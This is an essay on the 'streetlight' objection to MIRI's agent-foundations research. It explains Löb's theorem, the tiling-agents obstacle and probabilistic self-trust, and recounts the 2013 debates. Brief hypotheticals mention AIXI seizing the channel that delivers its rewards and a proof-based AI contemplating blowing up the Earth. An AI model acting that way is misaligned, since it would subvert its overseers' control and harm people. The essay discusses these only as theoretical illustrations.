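# The streetlight objection to formal research on AI agents

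## What the streetlight objection says, and the logic it concerns

The streetlight effect is the habit of looking for answers where looking is easy rather than where the answers are likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his wallet under a streetlight. The man says he dropped it in the park but is looking here because this is where the light is. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to a mailing list on language, found a version with a sober man in the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life* and guessed that later tellers made him drunk to explain his behaviour. By 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan was applying the joke to the social sciences.

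The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, has faced this complaint for more than a decade. Its mission is to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human machines goes well, and from about 2012 its researchers pursued that mission largely through mathematics. They asked how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and choose between actions, and how it could be confident in a successor that it builds. These reasoners were mathematical definitions, not programs that anyone ran. MIRI calls this work agent foundations. Its most ambitious part, which people who argued about it in 2017 called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), seeks a complete, principled account of reasoning and decision-making. The early dispute centred on a puzzle from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proofs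 to trust a successor using the same proof system.

Critics say MIRI picked the problems bearing on advanced AI that mathematicians could state exactly and make progress on, and gave little weight to whether those problems were relevant to decisions about real AI systems. If the critics are right, a run of new theorems is evidence that the researchers are good at proving theorems, but not that AI is getting safer.

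Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote openly about the ease of some research. His *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013) argued that scholars often leave easy theoretical discoveries unmade for decades. He guessed that these would be found in problems that have no quick commercial payoff, that few good researchers have spent time on, that new tools have opened up, or that matter only to people with unusual views. He thought this explained why so much of MIRI's research had made easy progress, though decision theory was an exception that puzzled him. Both critics and supporters of MIRI's research can cite his list, because researchers may have neglected a problem either because they overlooked it or because it wasn't worth their time, and the first person to work on it will find progress easy in either case.

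A related complaint is that agent foundations has no experiments. A researcher in the field reports in *Agent foundations* that people sometimes infer from this that the work is detached from reality, and the researcher finds it hard even to picture a relevant experiment. But experiments would not answer the streetlight objection, because researchers can also choose experiments for being easy to run rather than for addressing the important questions.

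### Three charges under one joke

People who invoke the joke may be making any of three charges, and the replies to them differ.

The charge of irrelevance matches the usual version of the joke, in which the man searches under the streetlight but his wallet is in the park. Applied to MIRI, it means that no real AI system will ever run into the problem, so even an elegant solution would be useless. Anyone who makes this charge needs to give some account of how advanced AI systems will work, since the claim is about those systems and not about the mathematics.

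A milder charge is that the effort is misspent because researchers are few and their time would do more good elsewhere, though the problem may well matter. The joke fits this charge badly, because the drunk knows where he dropped his wallet and researchers don't know where to look. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short post on The Universe of Disco, argues that a man who knows he lost his wallet in a dark alley wastes his time under the lamp, but that a man who doesn't know where he lost it should look under the lamp first, provided he is ready to move on.

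Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man thinks there is a 20% chance that the wallet is under the lamp and an 80% chance that it is in the alley. If it is under the lamp, he has a 50% chance of finding it in an hour of searching there; if it is in the alley, he has a 5% chance. An hour under the lamp then has a 10% chance of success, and an hour in the alley has a 4% chance, so he starts under the lamp. After one fruitless hour, the chances for the next hour are 5.6% under the lamp and 4.4% in the alley, so he stays. After two fruitless hours, they are 2.9% and 4.7%, so he should move to the alley, even though he was right to start under the lamp.

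In research nobody knows these numbers, and arguments about misspent effort are mostly about their values. The man learns almost nothing about the alley from an hour of searching under the lamp, except that the wallet is a bit more likely to be there. In science, though, working on an easy problem can teach researchers the methods and concepts they need for a hard one. This is the usual defence of toy models, which are deliberately simplified problems that people study in the hope of learning about harder ones.

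The charge of forgetting is aimed at the researchers more than the problem. It is that they chose an easy problem to stand in for a hard one, and over time came to treat the easy problem as their job. Something similar happened in medicine. In the early 1980s cardiologists began giving heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, because patients with steady heartbeats survived more often and a heartbeat is easy to measure. About ten years later they learned that the drugs, though they did steady the heartbeat, were killing patients.

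In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth explains how researchers across a whole field could forget its hard problems. He imagines two newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob takes on an easier problem, produces some small tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are working on easy problems, even if nobody was lazy or dishonest. Wentworth adds a second mechanism, in which a researcher glimpses the hard problem, sees no way to approach it, flinches away, and then finds a justification for working on something easier. He thinks that most often the researcher has no justification at all, and never asks whether the easy problem helps with the hard one because everyone around her treats the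 work as useful.

Wentworth was writing about AI safety researchers in general, and he says he takes it as given that most of them are searching under the light. So he describes a mechanism but does not count cases. He also concedes that the mechanism would favour easy problems even if they happened to be the right ones. This matters for MIRI too, because showing that researchers picked a problem because it was easy removes one reason to think it relevant but does not show that it is irrelevant.

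### Proof, truth and Gödel's second theorem

A formal proof system has a precisely defined language, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical. A sentence P is provable in a system T, written "T proves P", if some proof in T ends with P. "Provable" always means provable in a particular system. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

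That definition does not involve truth. A system is sound if everything provable in it is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

Kurt Gödel found a way to make arithmetic describe its own proofs by assigning a code number to every sentence and every proof. Checking a proof is a computation, and Peano arithmetic can express any computation on whole numbers, so it can express "some number codes a proof of P" as a sentence about numbers, which logicians abbreviate as □P. "T proves P" is a fact about the system T, seen from outside, whereas □P is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove.

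The box also lets us express a system's consistency in arithmetic, as the sentence that 0 = 1 has no proof in the system. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why this is less alarming than it sounds. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe that it is consistent. Someone already convinced that T is sound can add "T is consistent" as a new axiom. The resulting system is stronger but cannot prove its own consistency either, and the same is true each time the step is repeated. One can also add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic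 is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. The new system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but it proves a falsehood, so consistency does not guarantee soundness.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent, by construction, to its own provability. Is it provable? Martin Löb answered in 1955 that it is, and proved something more general:

> If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

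Anyone who thinks a system T is sound believes "if P is provable in T, then P" for every sentence P. Logicians call such a statement, that what a system proves is true, a reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P, which makes the statement trivial. So for a sentence that T has not settled, T cannot prove that a proof of it would be reliable.

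The proof resembles a well-known bad argument, Curry's paradox, which the textbook uses to conclude that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what S says, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

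The argument fails because arithmetic cannot define "true" for its own sentences. It can define "provable", and Löb's proof makes that substitution. It needs three facts about the box:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves that if "P implies Q" and P are both provable, then Q is provable.
- T proves that if P is provable, then □P is provable too.

It also needs Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences, which yields a sentence S such that T proves S equivalent to "if □S, then P". The proof assumes that T proves "if □P, then P" and proceeds as follows.

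1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if □S, then P" is provable, since it is equivalent to S. By the third fact □S is provable as well. Combining those two proofs gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if □S, then □P".
2. By assumption T proves "if □P, then P". Chaining this to step 1, T proves "if □S, then P".
3. That sentence is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. By the first fact, T proves □S.
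5. Steps 2 and 4 together give P. So T proves P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves its own consistency, meaning it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in T. Then T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* shows, so the two are nearly equivalent. If T proves "if P is provable, then P", then T plus the axiom "not P" proves that P is not provable in T. P is not provable in T exactly when T plus "not P" is consistent, so T plus "not P" has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means T already proves P.

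The proof uses only the self-referring sentence and the three facts about the box. It would work for any other notion that satisfied those facts, but it doesn't apply to a notion of belief or confidence that breaks one of them. So it matters whether a reasoner's confidence in itself has to satisfy all three.

### Difficulties that come from the formalism

A formalism artifact is a difficulty that exists only because of the mathematical tool someone chose, and that vanishes with another tool. The physics of black holes has a clean example. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the solution of Einstein's equations for the space around a spherical mass. In his coordinates the interval between two nearby events is

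ds² = −(1 − R/r) c² dt² + dr²/(1 − R/r) + r² dΩ²

where r measures distance from the centre, R is the radius of the horizon (the surface from inside which nothing can escape), and dΩ covers the two angles. The formula breaks down in two places. At r = R the second term divides by zero. At r = 0 the quantity R/r is infinite.

In 1960 Martin Kruskal and George Szekeres separately published coordinates in which the singularity at the horizon disappears. The terms that caused it are replaced by a factor (4R³/r)·e^(−r/R), which is finite at the horizon, where r = R, but still infinite at the centre, where r = 0. Physicists can confirm this with a measure of curvature that is the same in every coordinate system. For a black hole it equals 12R²/r⁶, which is also finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre. The singularity at the horizon was therefore an artifact of Schwarzschild's coordinates,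 but the one at the centre is a feature of the theory that no change of coordinates removes.

For MIRI's puzzles, the corresponding question is whether they are like the horizon or like the centre. This is harder to answer than in physics, partly because, as *Agent foundations* says, researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. The field also has no equivalent of the curvature formula. Neither side published a procedure for telling the cases apart, so the three tests below are provisional and were devised for this report from arguments that both sides used.

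One test is whether the difficulty persists when the formalism changes. Both sides of the debate over the work on Löb's theorem appealed to it. Critics pointed out that a reasoner need not run on proofs, while defenders expected self-reference to cause similar trouble for reasoners that use probabilities. The new formalism must still do the job the original was for, because a change of formalism can remove a problem by removing the subject being studied. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication escapes Gödel's theorems because it is too weak to describe its own proofs.

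*Do competent reasoners, such as humans, face a similar obstacle?* In the discussion under Muehlhauser's post, a critic observed that people seem quite able to predict their own future behaviour in spite of Löb's theorem. Someone replied that nobody has a formal account of how they do it. Both remarks can be true, in which case the obstacle belongs to the formalism, but there is still something about reasoning that nobody understands. If people do run into the same difficulty, the case for calling it an artifact of the formalism is much weaker.

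*Would solving it change what a designer does?* The charge of irrelevance depends on this test, and critics pressed it hardest. Defenders accepted a looser version, arguing that people who understand what they are building make fewer mistakes of kinds that nobody can list in advance. A difficulty can pass the other two tests and fail this one. For example, the singularity at the centre of a black hole is a real difficulty in physics, but no engineer has ever had to allow for it.

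## 2012 to mid-2013: the Löbian obstacle and the case for starting with it

MIRI came to Löb's theorem through a worry about programs that rewrite themselves. If a program writes a better version of itself, which then writes a better one, its goal might change along the way without anyone intending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe an idealised program to which this could not happen. They refined the description with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and another workshop in April 2013. That June, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) announced an early draft of about 20,000 words and asked readers to report mathematical errors.

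The draft concerns agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goal, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. The builder has to be able to trust what it builds. *Tiling agents*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, explains this trust as the builder's ability to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true, given that all of them share the same axioms.

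### How the obstacle arises

Call the builder A and the successor C. Both have the goal G and use the proof system T, and each takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. Suppose C has a fixed list of possible actions. For each action b on the list, let Safe(b) be the sentence "if C does b, then G comes about". C then does b only if T proves Safe(b).

A is deciding whether to build C. Building C is an action, so A needs a proof in T that G will come about if C exists and acts. The obvious proof has three steps.

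1. A has read C's program and knows its rule. So T proves "if C does b, then □Safe(b)", where the box, as before, means that a proof in T exists.
2. What T proves is true. So if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore, if C does b, Safe(b) holds, and since C has done b, G comes about.

Step 2 is the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" only when T proves Safe(b). So A can take step 2 for an action only if A has already proved for itself that the action is safe.

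If the list had only ten actions, A could check them all, and the theorem would cause no trouble. But the usual reason to build a successor is that it will know more than its builder, think faster, or meet situations the builder cannot foresee. The draft includes a requirement that a builder be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what the successor will do. The requirement is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters smarter than their author. A fails this requirement because it can approve C only by doing C's thinking in advance.

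Adding step 2 to T as a new axiom would make C's safeguard useless. Suppose we extend T to prove "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for every action on the list, where the box now refers to proofs in the extended system. By Löb's theorem, the extended system then proves Safe(b) for every action on the list, including any that would wreck the goal. A can now justify trusting C, but C acts on proofs in that system, so its rule permits every action on the list.

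This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even without dramatic self-improvement, because an agent that will still be running tomorrow is in effect its own successor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written a good deal about decision theory on LessWrong, gave an example in the discussion under Yudkowsky's announcement. A proof-based AI will one day have the option of blowing up the Earth. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that it will one day prove that blowing up the Earth is the best thing to do. It therefore cannot prove that staying switched on is better than destroying itself now. This seemed to Wei Dai to be a problem with making decisions purely on proofs, and to have little to do with self-modification.

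### Trust that runs out

The obstacle can be avoided because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness, not what it can prove about the soundness of a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding axioms about T₁. Anyone who believes Peano arithmetic is sound has good reason to accept all three systems.

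Suppose the first agent uses T₂ and wants to build a successor that acts on proofs in T₁. The step that failed before has become "if T₁ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", which is an axiom of T₂, so the first agent approves the successor without checking its individual actions. The second agent uses T₁ and can approve a third that acts on proofs in T₀, for the same reason. The third agent has only T₀, which contains no axioms about its own reliability. It can still take actions that it proves safe, but it cannot approve a fourth agent that uses T₀, and the sequence has no system below T₀ for a successor to use.

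Starting higher only postpones this. An agent with T₁₀₀₀ can have a line of a thousand successors. The first agent could even have a system that contains Tₙ for every finite n, but it must then choose a particular n for its successor, perhaps a very large one, and only finitely many more successors can follow.

Under this scheme, each successor can also prove less than its builder, although the program is supposed to improve. A successor will therefore sometimes refuse a good action because it lacks a proof that its builder had. The T₀ agent can't recover the extra axioms of T₁, because it has no proof that they are true and so, by its own rule, no grounds for adopting them.

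The draft also contains technical constructions that avoid the descent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged in their abstract that these only partly address the underlying puzzles, and MIRI researchers later looked for better ones, including model polymorphism.

### Replacing truth with probability

A different repair was to give up certainty. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz circulated a draft about a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". The four asked how close a language could come to doing this if it had a symbol for probability instead of truth.

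Let P(φ) be the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence φ, and suppose that P follows the usual rules of probability and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. The language also contains a symbol for P, so the reasoner can have opinions about its own opinions. The condition they wanted is that these opinions be accurate. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

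For example, if the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, the reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

They proved that an assignment satisfying this condition exists. The proof matches each assignment P with the set of assignments that are certain of every true fact of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, which means it is certain of these facts about itself. The theorem gives no method for computing that assignment, so the result shows that such a reasoner is possible in principle but does not describe one that anybody could run.

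A probabilistic version of the liar sentence shows why the inequalities must be strict. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 1". If P(L) were less than 1, the condition would make the reasoner certain that P(L) < 1, which is equivalent to L, so P(L) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(L) = 1. The reasoner is therefore certain that P(L) < 1, and it is wrong. But the condition also makes it certain that P(L) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other fraction less than 1, so its error is smaller than any positive real number. If the condition used "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", the reasoner would also have to be certain that P(L) is exactly 1. That contradicts its certainty that P(L) < 1, so no assignment of probabilities could satisfy the condition.

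This is a real gain for describing truth, since it reduces Tarski's impossibility to an infinitesimal error. But an agent needs more than this to trust itself. The condition is true of the assignment, but a builder that uses P to evaluate a successor that also uses P must believe that the condition holds. Suppose the reasoner were certain that P meets the condition and follows the rules of probability. It is already certain that P(L) < 1, so it could repeat the argument of the last paragraph. If P(L) < 1, then P assigns that inequality probability 1, so P(L) = 1. The reasoner would then be certain both that P(L) is less than 1 and that it equals 1. So no assignment can meet the condition and also assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. Gödel's second theorem has the same form, with consistency in place of the condition.

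The group tried a looser version, which one member described in the discussion of the tiling draft. Roughly, when the reasoner believes its probability for a sentence lies between a and b, the sentence should be true with a probability between a and b. The group had proved that an algorithm could achieve this if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program will stop. They had not found one that had the property and was certain of having it. The same person said that this had taken a great deal of work and that it was still unclear how much of Gödel's obstruction carries over to probabilities.

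The looser version bears on the first of the three tests in the last section, whether the difficulty persists when the formalism changes. It persisted in a milder form, as the impossibility for a proof-based agent became a narrower impossibility for one kind of probabilistic agent and an open question for others. That is some evidence that self-reference causes trouble beyond proof systems. It is weaker evidence than it may look, because the probabilistic reasoner is still an idealization from logic. It assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic and is completely certain about many of them, and the contradiction with L depends on that certainty.

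Wei Dai doubted that the group was solving the right problem even in probabilistic terms. He wanted a component that, shown a description of itself running for longer or with more memory, would consider it likely that that version's beliefs were closer to reality than its own. An AI with such a component would have a reason to build a more powerful version of itself, or to think for longer. He couldn't see how the published condition related to this. The reply was that a notion of truth has to come first, because one needs it even to say what "closer to reality" means. Wei Dai also thought it unlikely that anyone would solve self-trust for a probabilistic reasoner before understanding logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, mathematicians widely believe that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to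 check are hard to solve, but nobody could give the principles that make this belief reasonable.

### The case for proofs

Yudkowsky wrote that the draft used first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because it has useful machinery for statements about proofs, but that it represents most real environments poorly. He did not claim that a real AI would work like the agents in the draft, and he plainly admitted what a critic would allege, that the tool came first. He gave two arguments that the problem was worth having even though the tool was a poor fit.

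One concerned how risks add up. If each self-modification carries a small independent chance of catastrophe, a long enough series is almost sure to include one. With a risk of one in a million per step, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a million steps is about 63%. Yudkowsky had something like a billion steps in mind. Keeping the total risk below 1% over that many steps would require a risk per step under about one in a hundred billion, which nobody could establish by running tests. With proofs, if the axioms are true, every theorem is true, and the billionth proof is as reliable as the first. The remaining risk is that the axioms are false, and the agent takes that risk only once. He also expected the early self-modifications to happen inside a computer chip, where the same operation gives the same result every time and proofs about what a program will do are more realistic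 than proofs about the weather.

This argument explains why somebody might want an agent that relies on proofs. But one commenter pointed out that the risk need not be the same at every step. If the chances of failure were 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, their total would always stay under 2%. Another replied that somebody would have to explain why the risks should fall. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested that statistical methods could supply long-run guarantees without logic. So the requirement that failures should not accumulate may be sound even if proof is not the only way to meet it. Yudkowsky said that the eventual solution might not use theorems, though he guessed that it would have logic-like properties.

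His other argument was an analogy with chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the best. This method is easy to describe but useless in practice, and it is very far from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe even the unlimited method would be confused about the rules, or about what computing a chess move involves, and would have no hope of building a real chess program. Likewise, Yudkowsky argued, anyone who cannot solve the simple problems in the draft must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He allowed that nobody could be certain the analogy holds, and added that every line of investigation has to start somewhere.

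The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because unlimited computing power removes a restriction, while requiring an agent to act only on proofs adds one. A chess player who is stuck even with unlimited computing power is surely confused, but a problem that appears after adding a restriction may not exist without it. For example, someone who could not explain how to play perfect chess while blindfolded would not be showing any confusion about chess. The analogy holds only if the Löbian obstacle comes from reasoning about oneself in general, with the proof rule as a convenient way of displaying it, and that was the point in dispute.

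The draft's later chapters do contain problems that are less tied to proof. One is that an agent that weighs probabilities cannot split itself into an untrusted part that makes suggestions and a simple part that checks them, as a proof-based agent can. A new axiom never invalidates an old proof, so a proof-based agent can accept a proof from any source, however clever or untrustworthy, once it has checked that each step is valid. But an argument that makes an action look 95% likely to succeed may look worthless after one more piece of evidence, and a clever source could choose which evidence to show.

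Another problem is that agents with limited time can't insist on the best possible successor, because they can't examine all the candidates. But if they accept any successor that is good enough, they may accept a very poor one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program should replace itself when it can prove that doing so is better than continuing to search, but Yudkowsky thought this left too much unspecified. The draft does not solve either problem, even in part. Yudkowsky said the problems would have made much less sense to readers who had not first worked through the logical version.

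### The request for an example

The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked the most persistent questions in the thread, though he said he was seeking information more than issuing a challenge. He wanted a plausible, concrete example of a self-modification that the Löbian obstacle might block, and promised not to treat it as a prediction by Yudkowsky. He also asked whether the people who build advanced AI would run into the obstacle if MIRI did nothing. He could see why it would cause problems for an AI that made decisions purely on proofs, but not why it should arise in more realistic designs. Most upgrades, such as faster computers, better search methods or more efficient data compression, did not seem to him to involve the issue at all.

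He also pointed out that evolution and culture had produced people who change their own habits of thought without visible difficulty. For example, someone may resolve not to act when angry, or to work through Bayes' theorem explicitly in certain situations. If humans can do this, he argued, ordinary AI development would probably produce systems that can too. So either the obstacle would never matter, or people who were just trying to make their systems work would deal with it.

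One researcher on the problem, who claimed somewhat less extreme views than Yudkowsky's, gave the standard example of a chance to kill yourself in exchange for $10. An agent that cannot trust its own future decisions cannot prove that its future is worth more than $10. The researcher granted that real agents would probably not use mathematical logic in this naive way, and said that moving to probabilities weakens the impossibility proofs but does not prove that self-trust is possible. The researcher also thought Beckstead's argument from evolution would have counted equally against inventing formal logic, since humans had reasoned well enough without that too. Beckstead rejected the comparison. He replied that he was not calling a formal account useless, only saying that AI developers would get past the obstacle in some way, perhaps a different way from ours.

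The two sides were closer than they sounded. The researcher said that no one thought the world would end because people had built AIs that could not handle the Löbian obstacle; the problem was that existing formal frameworks did not explain how a reasoner could reason about itself. Beckstead found it plausible that such an explanation could matter for advanced AI. But it was not obvious to him that Löb's theorem was a reasonable place to start, and he was still struggling to imagine what would go wrong in practice without the research. The researcher answered that people might build powerful AI without a good framework for understanding what it would do. Beckstead said that this made more sense to him, and closed by saying that they roughly understood each other. The $10 example illustrates the theorem well, but only the kind of agent whose relevance Beckstead was asking about would face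 that choice.

One participant had understood MIRI's staff to think that anyone who wanted to build an AI that reliably benefits people would by default have to solve the Löb problem. Yudkowsky replied that, by default, someone able to build such an AI would not be troubled by the problem. He conceded that it was neither obvious nor certain that working on it brought such an AI closer, and that the work might turn out to be shallow. But he argued that "being able to state crisp difficulties to work on is itself rare and valuable". He thought researchers learn more about stable self-modification by engaging with the problem, and learn most where they can find out whether a proof works.

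This is a reasonable account of how research begins, but as an answer to the charge of irrelevance it amounts to admitting that nobody yet knew of a design decision that depended on the problem. Some of the other reasons people gave had even less to do with relevance. One commenter thought the problem was perhaps the closest to being fully formalised of those Yudkowsky had identified, which made it a good way to interest mathematicians in MIRI. A researcher on the project expected the mathematics to make concern about AI safety more credible, but agreed that strategic questions were probably more important. These may have been good reasons for a small organisation with few allies, but they would have applied to any sufficiently elegant problem.

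Jonah Sinick, the participant who had misread MIRI's position, asked why the model in the draft should be more relevant than others. He wrote that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions based on which values win games. If there were ten billion roughly equally plausible models of future AI, he argued, anyone who picked one to work on would almost certainly pick the wrong one. He thought the first advanced AI would more likely consist of many interacting specialised parts, as a human mind seems to, and that it would be better to wait until it was clearer what that AI would look like.

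Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over from one design to another, so research isn't like guessing one password out of ten billion. If someone proved that an economy could build another economy while keeping its basic prices fixed, he would count that as interesting progress on the same question. He cited AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build it, but its definition let critics say exactly what was wrong with it, such as that it would try to seize the channel that delivers its rewards. Yudkowsky said that if someone listed five important properties that the tiling agents lacked, this alone would make the effort worthwhile.

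That is the best reply in the thread because the benefit it describes does not depend on the model being right. It also implies that we can judge the program's success by whether later researchers used the formal failures to say something true about other kinds of reasoners.

### Muehlhauser's defence of the streetlight

On 24 June 2013, less than three weeks after the announcement, Muehlhauser published an essay that accepted the comparison with the drunk man. He advised starting under the streetlight and then moving into the dark. He argued that researchers have limited money, time and reasoning ability, and added the usual defence of toy models.

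He took support from two people who had nothing to do with the tiling draft. The mathematician George Pólya, in *How to Solve It*, told students who were stuck on a problem to try an easier related one first. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described progress in philosophy as a kind of bait and switch: people replace an unanswerable riddle Q with a scientific or mathematical question Q′ that captures part of what they wanted to know, and then, with luck, they answer Q′. Muehlhauser applied this to MIRI:

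- Q: how can its makers be sure that an AI which keeps rewriting itself will go on doing what they built it for?
- Q′: how can an agent approve successors like itself, generation after generation, despite Löb's theorem?

The advantages of Q′ were that it had already led to precise open problems, including those about probability and limited time, and to new formal results. Even a complete solution to Q′ would not settle Q, Muehlhauser added, so someone would have to check afterwards which parts of Q remained. Or Q might dissolve along the way, as the question of what force distinguishes living matter from dead matter dissolved in the twentieth century.

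Aaronson's impressive list of successful switches includes natural selection, game theory and the theory of computation. Because it contains only successes, someone choosing a Q′ in 2013 couldn't use it to estimate how often a precise substitute captures the part of the riddle that matters.

Muehlhauser's other example was GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most effective charities. It began with global health because the evidence there was strongest, although its co-founder Holden Karnofsky suspected that the best opportunities lay elsewhere. Even there, the search was hard. One influential estimate had put the cost of a deworming treatment at $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. In 2011 GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind such estimates, and correcting them raised the estimated cost roughly a hundredfold. Muehlhauser thought that this work had taught GiveWell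 lessons it could not have learned as clearly by starting with political campaigns or the reform of science, and that it was now ready to move into those harder areas.

The parallel with MIRI is imperfect. GiveWell's easy and hard questions were both about how much good a sum of money does, so a method that caught mistakes about deworming could also catch mistakes about other causes. MIRI could reliably check its work on Q′, since a proof is either valid or not. But checking the proofs couldn't detect a bad translation from Q to Q′, and nothing else in the program in 2013 could either.

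### Keeping hold of the original question

Wei Dai raised this problem of translation in the comments on the essay. People can argue over several answers to a vague question with no way to choose between them, so replacing it with a crisp question can help. But the vague question doesn't determine which crisp question should replace it, either. His approach was to collect many vague questions from one field and look for a single insight that answered them all, since many questions together constrain the answer much more tightly than any one of them does.

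Wei Dai gave the Sleeping Beauty problem as an example. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, they ask how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers say a half and some say a third. Wei Dai contrasted the people who worked on this one puzzle with his own attempt to deal with many such puzzles at once. That attempt had led him to updateless decision theory, a proposal about how an agent should choose a policy when it is uncertain about its own situation.

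Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician who later joined MIRI's staff, suggested that the people who worked on the separate puzzles had helped by supplying the questions for Wei Dai's theory to answer. Fallenstein defended MIRI's strategy on the same grounds, but said it would be rather surprising if one of the institute's current models, in which agents decide by proving things about each other, turned out to be useful in its existing form. Fallenstein also acknowledged that probability might be the wrong tool for logical uncertainty, but expected self-reference to cause trouble for a wide range of approaches and thought it sensible to work on ways around it in parallel with the other work.

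Wei Dai agreed that the puzzles had helped, but he warned that people can focus too much on crisp problems, think they have solved them, and argue endlessly over the solutions when they would do better to look at the bigger picture. Philosophers had published dozens of papers on Sleeping Beauty, and he did not think most of those after the first few had helped anyone towards his theory. Fallenstein concluded that they agreed it had been right to explore some puzzles first and then look for a common answer.

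They agreed on that case, but they were judging it with hindsight. Researchers can't tell during a program whether their next paper will be one of the useful early ones or one of the dozens that follow. Wei Dai's remark does suggest a warning sign, which is a growing literature on the puzzle itself without progress on the questions around it. He also admitted that he didn't know how the great unifying ideas had come about, or whether their inventors had set out to solve several problems at once. So his alternative to MIRI's method rested mainly on one success of his own.

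Another commenter asked Muehlhauser what would keep a researcher aiming at Q after a long series of easier replacements. Someone might set out to settle whether P equals NP, find that she must first solve some problems in information theory, and never go back because she likes those problems, can solve more of them, and gets more recognition for them. This is the charge of forgetting from the previous section, applied to a well-intentioned researcher. The essay's safeguard was to check the rest of Q once Q′ was solved, which gives no protection if Q′ stays unsolved for a long time or keeps leading to interesting questions. Muehlhauser had set no date for the check and had not said what result would count against the choice of Q′.

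The commenter noticed that this difficulty has the same form as the problem MIRI studies. A researcher who keeps replacing her problem with a more tractable one is also an agent that changes repeatedly and may lose its purpose. He called the problem of preventing this R, and asked what the easier version, R′, would be.

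## Late 2013: whether the obstacle matters outside formal logic

Jacob Steinhardt had already suggested using statistical methods instead of proofs. Later in 2013, he made a more detailed case against the Löbian obstacle in a comment on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt worked on both machine learning and software verification, so he could compare MIRI's problem with tools already in use.

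He doubted that researchers leave much easy work undone. Others had already explored almost every promising idea he had, and he got furthest on problems that needed a combination of tools that few people had mastered. He guessed that machine learning researchers use up most of the easy applications of a new tool within five years. So he wanted another explanation for MIRI's run of easy results. He agreed with Muehlhauser that MIRI's unusual views probably explained them, but he thought those views came from misunderstanding the context of its own research. His main example was the draft on a reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities, which he found interesting but thought MIRI had oversold.

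### Two counterexamples

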